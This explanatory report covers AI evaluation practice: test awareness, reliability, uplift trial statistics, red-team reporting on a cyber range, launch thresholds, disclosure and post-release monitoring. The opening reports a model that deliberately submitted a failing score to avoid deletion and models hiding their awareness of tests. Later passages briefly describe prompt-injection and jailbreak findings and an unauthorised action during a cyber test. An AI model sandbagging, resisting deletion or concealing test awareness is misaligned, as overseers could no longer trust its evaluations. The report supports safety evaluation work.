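Capability benchmarks can also be unreliable, because a model may deliberately fail them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

The network asks evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. This is a low bar because, as the network cautions, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS reports that in the UK institute's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who relied on the transcripts would have missed nearly all of this awareness.

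Even a good measure of test awareness wouldn't be enough to interpret a score. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals during its behavioural audits and linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A standard could require that estimate. The simplest method is peralice's: run the test with and without a line announcing it, and report both results.

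That method fails when a model already suspects a test in nearly every run, because the extra line adds no information. Equal scores could then mean that awareness has no effect or that it distorts both scores equally. Comparing test results with real use avoids this problem. Once its agent is live, the pharmacy chain could have pharmacists grade a random sample of real answers, with customers' names removed, and check whether the agent does about as well as it did on similar benchmark questions. The chain can't use this comparison to decide whether to launch, and OpenAI expects that tests will need to become more realistic with each generation of models.

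### Reliability and discrimination

Two comments to NIST argue that a well-run benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers at Princeton University want reliability to be an objective in its own right. They divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are).

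Two hypothetical agents that both score 80% show why consistency matters. The first always fails on the same 100 of the chain's 500 questions, so the chain can send those topics to a pharmacist. The second has an 80% chance of answering correctly each time it is asked any question, independent of its other answers, so the chain can't identify topics to send to a pharmacist. If five customers ask it the same question, the chance that all five get the right answer is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

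In their own study, the researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The models they tested are now at least a year old, so the gap may have changed, but the finding is a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy.

NIST's best reply is that running each question five times in each of three wordings would multiply the bill by 15, and an evaluator who only wants to reject the weakest of ten products doesn't need the extra runs. The draft also lists the number of runs per question among its settings and notes that many of its practices apply to robustness. This reply works for a first screening but is much weaker for an agent that will act without a person checking it. For such agents, the final version could make repeated runs the default.

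The second comment came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations. NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models that recommend houses showed racial bias or steered buyers towards or away from areas because of the buyers' race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators define what to measure. The groups ask NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit part of the objective in fields such as housing, lending and health care, with results for each protected group. During the trial, staff who read the raw data also found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

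NIST could answer that AI 800-2 is voluntary advice on method for any evaluation objective, and can't determine which discrimination laws apply to a particular product. The letter itself says that current benchmarks were not designed to detect these kinds of discrimination, so an immediate requirement might lead evaluators to run a poor test and declare the system fair.

But reporting results by group needs no new legal theory, and an average can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 450 of the chain's questions are in English and 50 are in Spanish, and the agent gets 82% of the English ones and 62% of the Spanish ones right. Its overall score is still 80%. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on the Spanish result is about 13 points. To bring it down to 5 points, the chain would have to plan for about 360 Spanish questions before the test.

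## Measuring how much a model helps people do harm

A model's test score is a poor guide to how much the model helps a person. Suppose the model behind the pharmacy chain's agent correctly answers 90% of a set of questions about prescription fraud. A would-be forger might still get nothing from it, because he asks vague questions or lacks the skill to print a convincing prescription. He might also have been able to find everything he needed with a search engine. A low score can mislead too, because a model that fails half the questions may still supply the one step he couldn't work out himself.

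An uplift study measures the help directly. The chain could recruit volunteers and randomly split them into two groups, one with the agent and the internet and one with only the internet. Everyone would have a day to produce a prescription that a pharmacist would accept. The uplift is the success rate with the agent minus the success rate without it.

Random assignment prevents more skilled users from choosing to automate, as they probably did in the Crucible comparison. The group without the agent shows what people could do anyway, which is the baseline NIST's draft AI 800-1 calls for.

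The chain shouldn't train 200 strangers to forge real prescriptions, so the volunteers forge one for an invented medicine, on an invented clinic's form with security features that no real form uses. The chain also chooses its measure of success in advance, so that it can't try ten measures afterwards and report the most favorable one. For example, it might count a forgery as a success if two of three pharmacists accept it without knowing which group it came from.

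NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Until a final version exists, a contract that calls for an uplift study should specify how participants are assigned to groups, the comparison group, the stand-in task and the outcome.

### About 200 people in each group

Suppose 10% of people can forge the prescription without the agent, and the chain wants to know whether the agent raises that to 20%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the agent makes no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This second figure is the study's power. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

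n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The chain therefore needs about 400 volunteers in all. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 15%, would take nearly 700 in each group.

Many studies are much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for the research institute RAND and discussed 16 uplift studies with them. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study of the median size, split into two groups of 55, would detect a rise from 10% to 20% only about a third of the time.

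*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines, one of which would lower the acceptable chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. With that change, 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.81, and the chain needs about 330 people in each group.

Their reason is that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. That makes sense for a company claiming that its product makes office workers faster, but in a study of forgery, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. If the chain adopted the 0.5% threshold but still recruited only 200 people for each group, it would miss a real doubling about half the time. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to report the effect size with a confidence interval and treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree.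 A safety team can do both whichever threshold it picks.

### Two trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Each worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

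All participants could use ordinary websites. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, with the safety classifiers off. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

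Other measures tended to favour AI. On one of the central tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is plausible, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, and its interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

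The gap on growing cells was clearer among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). However, excluding people who dropped out can bias a randomized comparison, because having AI may affect who stays. Kelly and colleagues recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they started in.

In the participants' chats, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

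A trial with computer-based tasks came out very differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial used eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Experts with only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. But models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

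These results are compatible. Answering a question about an experiment doesn't require manual skill or weeks of keeping cells alive, and that physical work probably explains much of the difference. It may not explain all of it, since the trials also differed in their participants and scoring. The choice between the two kinds of trial depends on what is stopping the person in the threat model. If the pharmacy's forger lacks only knowledge, a test on a computer may be enough, but if he has trouble making the document, the volunteers need printers so that they can try to make one.

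### What a null result supports

The laboratory trial didn't detect an effect on its main outcome (a null result), but this doesn't show that AI had no effect. By the formula above, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

The result is still strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within two months. About 95% of the people with AI failed to finish the central tasks, even with the classifiers off. The uncertainty about the comparison hardly affects this conclusion, because it depends on the low success rate in the AI group.

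An evaluator needs a different test to show that a model gives little or no uplift. Kelly and colleagues suggest equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then try to rule out an effect that large. Suppose the chain decides that it could tolerate a rise of less than 5 percentage points in successful forgeries. If the true rate is 10% in both groups, the chain needs about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise with 95% confidence. A non-significant result with 50 people in each group would not, by itself, rule out such a rise.

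Even a precise estimate of no uplift applies only to the task and people studied. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule it out on others. Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist, or a forger who used to work for a printer, may need only one missing answer and know at once how to use it.

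Because people get better at using AI, a study of what volunteers can do with a model today may underestimate what users will be able to do over the next few years, which the developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. As with red-teaming, a null result obtained with the safeguards on may also not hold once someone gets past them.

### Models that change mid-study, and other problems

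The RAND interviews identified nine problems. The table applies each to the forgery study and gives remedies from the practitioners and from Kelly and colleagues' guidelines.

| Problem | How it could affect the forgery study | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task covers only some routes to harm | Volunteers forge paper forms, but thieves may prefer electronic ones | State which routes the study leaves out, and measure progress on each step |
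| It is unclear what to compare AI with | Ordinary search engines now include AI answers | Name the tools people would otherwise use, and agree on common comparisons across studies |
| The right people are hard to recruit | Students stand in for criminals | State whom the results apply to |
| Skill with AI varies | Someone who has never used a chatbot gets little from it | Train everyone, or measure skill first and balance it between the groups |
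| The model changes | The supplier tightens a filter in the second week | Get the supplier to keep one version fixed |
| AI reaches the comparison group | A volunteer opens a chatbot on his phone | Supply the computers, block AI sites, and let people admit to cheating without penalty |
| Expectations affect effort | Volunteers with the agent try harder because they expect it to work | Hide the groups from graders and analysts |
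| Secrecy hides the method | The supplier publishes only "no significant uplift" | Give trusted readers more detail than the public |
| Results go out of date | A new model appears before the report | Combine several kinds of evidence |

The problem most specific to AI is that the model can change during a study, whereas a drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial. One practitioner designing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests, although it was nominally the same. If such a change reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison may still be fair, but it measures a product that changed partway through. If it reaches only some of the group, people in the same group have received different treatments.

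A fixed version solves this, but only the developer can provide it. In the laboratory trial, people could switch freely between the three companies' models. This was realistic, but it means the result describes access to the leading models of that summer and can't be attributed to any one of them.

Choosing a comparison group becomes harder as AI spreads. Suppose each new model raises the forgers' success rate by 3 points over the model before it. If every study gives its comparison group the previous model, five successive studies will each report a small uplift while the success rate climbs by 15 points. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. A comparison group with no AI would show the full rise, but not how much a particular release adds to what is already available. A study could include both comparisons, but it would need a third group and another 200 people.

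The comparison group can cheat more easily in these studies than in a drug trial, where it usually can't get the drug. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the supplied laptops and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported occasionally using AI, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Paying participants for success makes their motivation more like a real forger's, but it also gives the comparison group more reason to cheat.

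The evidence for the remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problems. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Their list shows what can go wrong but not how often. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves a study, and that small teams may not have the resources to follow all 33.

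### Studies that are slower than model releases

The laboratory trial had 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 scheduled participant-hours. It ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. The models it tested are now well over a year old. Researchers can't rerun the trial on newer models as easily as they would a benchmark, because the original volunteers have already learned the tasks and each new model needs new ones.

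The forgery study would be cheaper, but it would still mean paying 400 people for an eight-hour day, or 3,200 hours in total. At an assumed $30 an hour, that comes to $96,000, excluding the pharmacists' pay for grading the results. A developer with millions of users can justify that cost more easily than a pharmacy chain, which would do better to ask its supplier for a study of the underlying model.

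Evaluators who need quicker evidence can test the model alone on the same tasks, with strong elicitation. In the computer-based trial, Zhang found that models alone often outperformed the people using them. On that kind of task, the model's own score may therefore be a rough high estimate of what a novice could do with it. It would be a poor estimate for physical work, or for an expert who can correct the model's mistakes.

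The RAND study suggests combining uplift results with forecasts and scenario analysis, which can at least account for models and users that don't exist yet. Its practitioners also propose running a pilot with AI agents as participants, to find broken tasks before people take part, and using a product's gradual release as a natural experiment. If the pharmacy chain gave its agent to half its branches a month early, it could compare how fast staff resolve complaints with and without the agent. This would work much less well for measuring help with forgery, because successful forgers don't report their results.

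When a release date falls before the end of an uplift study, the developer has to decide what to assume in the meantime. If the quicker tests are worrying, it can restrict access or keep stricter filters on until the study's results come in. The model will then needlessly refuse some honest users' requests for a few months. If the developer releases the model without those limits and has guessed wrong, forgers or attackers might use it to harm people.

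## Reporting findings and deciding what to do about them

The people who decide whether to release an AI system have rarely watched the tests, so they depend on the written report. Suppose the pharmacy chain's red team wrote only that 2 of its 14 attacks on the new agent succeeded. The board couldn't tell from this whether a thief could do the same, and a second team couldn't repeat the attacks without knowing which version the first team attacked, whether the filter was on, and how long each attack took.

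### The Zero Energy report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much fuller report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on 1 December 2026. It describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and had planted no route for them to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

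The table lists what a second team needs from any test report and gives the entries for Zero Energy. Some details come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

| What a report should state | Zero Energy |
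|---|---|
| System and version | A pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, tested on 10–13 November; GPT-6 Astra; GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off |
| Access | A machine on the network, with no login credentials and no internet. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal servers. |
| Attacker's effort | No human help. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. |
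| Scoring rule | A run succeeds if the model recovers the stored, scrambled form of the research network's administrator password |
| Failures by severity | Only one goal, which each run reached or missed |
| What the test left out | Evading a security team, cloud services, real users, and how much the models could help a human attacker |
| Who ran it and who paid | A government institute, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The costs are at OpenAI's public prices. |

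The last row matters because a tester who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to soften the findings. If the chain's supplier pays the outside firm that tests the agent, the report should disclose the payment and any right the supplier had to change the text.

### How the conditions change the result

Twelve successes in 12 runs look like certainty. If the runs are independent, the method used earlier for the chain's 300 clean trials puts the lowest plausible success rate at

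0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78,

so AISI can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in at least 78% of runs on this network. The bound doesn't apply to other networks.

The test was run with the safeguards off, so it didn't show that an OpenAI customer could carry out the same attack. The result matters more to an organisation worried about attackers who get past the safeguards or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models of comparable ability during 2027.

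Protection software ran on the network's machines, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to step in, though the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and would fit into one night. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A clinic with nobody on duty at night is closer to the test conditions than a bank with round-the-clock staff.

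The setup error, in a router, let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's own review had missed it. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but not of whether they can gain one. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

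Two smaller conditions also helped the models. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also had only security updates from before September 2026.

Other conditions held the models back, and they might have done better with a bigger token budget, better supporting software or a human guide. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on easier ranges, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per run. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC weighed all this and advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice seems reasonable even if the router error made the test much easier, because many real attackers start with some access to the network.

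### How much developers leave out

Few published results come with this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the paper looked for.

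Outside checks were rare too. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. In matched comparisons, developers supplied none of the reproducibility settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6%. The study collected its data automatically from existing databases, so it may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere.

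*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. On each report's best-documented benchmark, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

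One case shows how much a missing detail can matter. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators used their recommended format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, so other companies were probably doing worse at the time, though practice may have improved since. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) bases its checklist on shortcomings noticed in earlier reports and on expert feedback. A high score therefore means that a report contains what those experts wanted to see, not that a second team has repeated the test. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, for which access and the attacker's effort matter most.

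### Severity, fixes and retests

Once it has the full report, the chain has to decide which failures to fix before launch. It can rate each one by how bad the harm would be, how many people it could affect and how easily it could happen. An attack success rate covers only the last of these. The findings below are invented.

| Finding | Severity | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request in verse makes the agent show another customer's prescription | Critical: a script could repeat it for every customer | The database checks who is logged in before it releases a record | The original poem, 500 variants and two days of new attacks |
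| Misspelt drug names lead to unsafe dose advice in 14 of 1,000 tricky questions | Critical: it could kill an honest customer | The agent confirms the drug's name and passes unclear cases to a pharmacist | 1,000 new tricky questions |
| A hidden instruction in a delivery note triggers a $40 refund | Medium: the chain loses money but can limit the loss | A person approves any second refund within a month | The original attack from 20 fresh accounts, then new wordings |
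| The agent swears when a customer asks it to | Low | None before launch | None |

If the chain sorted this list by success rate, the swearing might come first and the unsafe doses last.

The fix for the prescriptions is easier to check because it is outside the model. A database that releases only the logged-in customer's records will do so no matter how someone words the request, whereas a model that has learned to refuse requests written as poems may still comply with one written as a song.

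A retest needs to include the original attack, new attacks, and some ordinary questions to check whether the agent has started refusing honest customers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't cover new attacks that someone might invent.

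### A threshold set before the results

The chain also needs to set a failure limit for launching the agent, and NIST's Generative AI Profile likewise suggests minimum thresholds for deployment decisions. Suppose the board agrees before testing to launch only if the agent gives at most 10 unsafe answers to 1,000 tricky dose questions. An agent that truly fails on 0.5% of such questions would pass about 99% of the time, while one that fails on 2% would pass only about 1% of the time.

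Suppose the board waits for the results before setting a limit, and the agent gives 14 unsafe answers. The commercial director points out that newly trained staff make about 15 mistakes on the same questions, so the board sets the limit at 15. If the agent had given 19 unsafe answers, someone could have found a reason to set it at 20. Each argument may sound sensible, but the agent with the 2% failure rate would then pass as easily as the better one, and the test would not help the chain decide.

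Retesting can also make a fixed threshold ineffective. An agent with a true rate of 1.2% has about a 35% chance of staying within the 10-answer limit by luck. If the chain changed nothing and retested the agent on 1,000 new questions each time, the agent would have about an 88% chance of passing within five tries. The plan should therefore allow a retest only after a real fix, and the report should include every attempt.

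If a threshold turns out to be wrong, the board can still change it, provided it records the reason, gets the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from the launch, and tests the agent again with new questions.

Thresholds stated in words leave more room for argument. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by devising and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". In August 2026 the company said that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and it now places both Astra models there, Diario TI reports. The Zero Energy result fits the wording fairly well, although one could object that a network without defenders isn't a hardened target.

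OpenAI still released both models, with safeguards. A threshold should therefore come with a stated consequence, such as no release, release with stricter filters, or release only to approved customers. Testing also needs to finish early enough for that consequence to take effect. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, which left little time for AISI's findings to change anything.

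Someone must have the authority to enforce the limit. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October leave that authority to senior leaders. If five directors share the duty, each may assume that another has read the report. The chain would do better to give its chief pharmacist the power to stop the launch on her own and make sure her bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. The board could overrule her only by a recorded vote.

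### Whom to tell, and what to publish

Anyone whose systems or data a test has affected should be told first. After a model took unauthorised actions online during a cyber test, the AI Security Institute notified GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing its account. Notice isn't always so prompt. The security executive writing in TechRadar counts 84 days between a breach by an OpenAI agent and the company's notice to Australia, and about four months before Google confirmed a breach in May.

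The developer needs the working attack to fix the flaw. A government agency may also need it if the attack could help someone build a weapon or damage critical infrastructure. According to The Vanguard USA, organisations following the October practices should share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, beyond any legal duty to report, and give the public details as early as feasible where appropriate.

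People disagree most about publishing the attack itself. Supporters argue that outsiders can't find mistakes in a method they can't see. Reed and colleagues add that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, when more reviewers would be especially useful. Publication also warns other organisations that use the same model and pressures slow suppliers.

Opponents answer that anyone can copy a published attack. A developer may need weeks to retrain a model, and the new version may still fail on a close variant of the attack. Published test questions can also end up in training data. The public competitions showed that attacks on one model often work on others, so more organisations need the warning, but more are also exposed if the attack spreads.

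This dispute is much more about the attack text than the test conditions. Knowing that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, no passwords and no internet helps a reader judge the result but is almost useless to a thief. So the chain can publish the conditions, success rates, severity ratings and state of each fix right away, and hold back the poem until the fix works or the 90 days in its plan run out.

Secrecy can also hide poor work. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), workshop participants said that some organisations have incentives to withhold information that is useful to society but unflattering to themselves. STREAM partly addresses this by allowing a report to earn credit for a detail withheld for security reasons if an outside party attests to it. One example question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would also give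 readers some idea of what the test involved.

Outside researchers who find a flaw without a contract lack the waiver that protects the chain's red team, and they may not know where to report it. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and research cited in AI 800-4 found no central body to receive such reports. The October practices recommend channels for incoming reports, the National Law Review notes, but these do little good if researchers fear being sued or losing their accounts.

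The chain could publish an address for reports and promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they stop as soon as they reach a stranger's record, delete their copy and wait 90 days before publishing. This promise, called a safe harbour, binds only the chain, so the supplier would have to make its own, and neither promise could stop a prosecutor. But a thief who is caught may claim to be a researcher, so the conditions need to be strict enough to tell the two apart.

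### Testing after release

Even a thorough test covers only one version of a system under one set of conditions. After launch, the supplier may update the model, customers may ask about a drug that didn't exist during testing, and attackers will try new ideas. Rao and colleagues conclude that organisations need to keep measuring deployed systems and use the results to improve the tests before the next release.

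AI 800-4 is a final report, but it contains no instructions. It organises problems raised in 87 papers and at three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The table applies the report's six monitoring categories to the pharmacy's agent.

| Monitoring | What the chain could watch | Gap or barrier in AI 800-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether dose advice stays accurate | Few reliable correct answers to compare with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
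| Operational | Whether the agent stays available | Logs are scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Whether customers misread the advice | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | New attacks through stolen logins | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the agent follows privacy rules | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; laws vary and change |
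| Large-scale impacts | Whether people stop consulting pharmacists | No settled measure of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Some problems affect every category. Participants said they had no trusted standards for monitoring, too few qualified staff and too little information from the companies whose models they used. Monitoring can also invade the privacy of the people it is supposed to protect, because checking advice about medicines requires the chain to read what customers wrote about their health. The report records what participants and researchers said, so it can't show how common each problem is or which does the most harm.

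One gap it lists is the lack of agreed thresholds for acting on a change, but the chain can set its own. Suppose pharmacists check a random 200 dose answers each week, with names removed, and normally find 0.5% unsafe, or one a week. If the chain investigates whenever they find four or more, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. If the true rate rises to 2%, the chain has a 57% chance of noticing in the first week and an 81% chance within two. A larger sample would detect the change sooner but take up more of the pharmacists' time. NIST's (2026) summary of AI 800-4 leaves open how often organisations should monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

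An incident alert is useful only if the companies in the supply chain can find the cause. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that AI incidents can be hard to reproduce and that suppliers often hold the records, ExecutiveGov reports. They wanted contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and the preservation of evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing as subjects for future work, but the agency has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

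Until that guidance arrives, the chain has to negotiate its own terms. The contract could require the supplier to announce every change to the model a week ahead, keep the agent's logs for a year and report incidents within a day. Each announced change would require rerunning the 1,000 dose questions and the old attacks. The limit would still be 10 unsafe answers, and the same chief pharmacist could still switch the agent off.

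## Writing the generative-AI profile

The pharmacy chain made all those decisions about a single agent. An organisation with several generative AI systems would have to make them for each one, and would probably forget some. A profile gives the organisation the same questions to answer every time.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that drafts discharge summaries from patients' notes. Each summary goes to the patient and the family doctor. A draft might read well but falsely state that a patient has no allergies. The hospital already uses the AI RMF for its other AI systems and now needs a profile for generative AI.

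The hospital can borrow much of the text for its profile from NIST's Generative AI Profile, which lists risks and many suggested actions, but it has to add its own measurements, limits and names. The work has seven steps: fix the scope and the actors, list the risks, attach actions to parts of the AI RMF, attach a measurement to each risk, set thresholds, assign responsibility, and plan revisions. NIST doesn't prescribe a layout (*AI RMF Profiles*, 2023), so the hospital can choose its own.

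### Why the general framework isn't enough

One of the hospital's older AI programs sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture". It can give only two answers, so the hospital can easily count how often each is wrong. The summarising tool can write any sentence, and a false one can look just like a true one. NIST calls such false output confabulation and considers it a natural result of how generative models work. They produce text that statistically resembles their training data, and this text is often accurate but can be false. The hospital must therefore define what an error is before it can count the tool's errors.

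One generative model can also do many jobs. The model behind the discharge tool might also write insurance letters, and its developer can't test every use. Doctors may start asking the tool to suggest a diagnosis, a use nobody tested. Organisations that rely on the same few models are exposed to the same failures, so one fault could appear in hundreds of hospitals at once.

The hospital depends on its suppliers, too. It will probably buy the tool from a software company that rents the model from a developer, which trained it on more data than people could check. If the tool invents an allergy, the fault may be hard to trace to one component, NIST warns. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from the AI RMF, adds that a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that uses its system, and may not disclose how.

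Deliberate misuse is also a bigger concern with generative AI than with the X-ray program. A fracture detector would be hard to use for a crime, but a model that writes convincing medical letters for doctors can also write them for fraudsters.

Two civil-society groups worried about treating generative AI separately from other AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that focusing too narrowly on it could lead organisations to manage risks piecemeal and overlook important ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of general AI risks, since many of the same techniques work for both. In the final profile, NIST partly addressed this concern by tying every action to an existing part of the AI RMF and noting that the framework's own recommendations still apply. The hospital can likewise keep the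 discharge tool and the X-ray program in one risk register.

### Scope and actors

The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests describing the system, its main capabilities, how people will use it and what the profile leaves out. The hospital might write that its profile covers English-language discharge summaries for adults, with a doctor checking and signing each one. It might exclude the children's wards, where doses depend on weight, and any use of the tool for diagnosis.

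A profile should make clear whether it describes the present or the goal. NIST calls the first a current profile and the second a target profile. If a hospital's current profile records that nobody checks the summaries its AI tool writes, and its target profile calls for a test of 1,000 summaries, the hospital can use the difference to plan its work.

The actors here are the model's developer, the company that sells the tool, the hospital's managers and the doctors who sign the summaries. Patients and family doctors never use the tool, but the list should include them because a false summary could harm or mislead them.

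SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, complained that the April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile mostly failed to distinguish between organisations at different points in the supply chain. A hospital, for example, can't document the sources of a developer's training data, while a developer can't easily watch how a ward uses its model's summaries. The final version still leaves each organisation to work out which actions apply to it. The hospital should therefore go through the list and mark each action as its own job, its supplier's or nobody's. It needs contract terms to cover the supplier's jobs, and NIST's suggestions include a clause that lets the buyer evaluate a supplier's processes.

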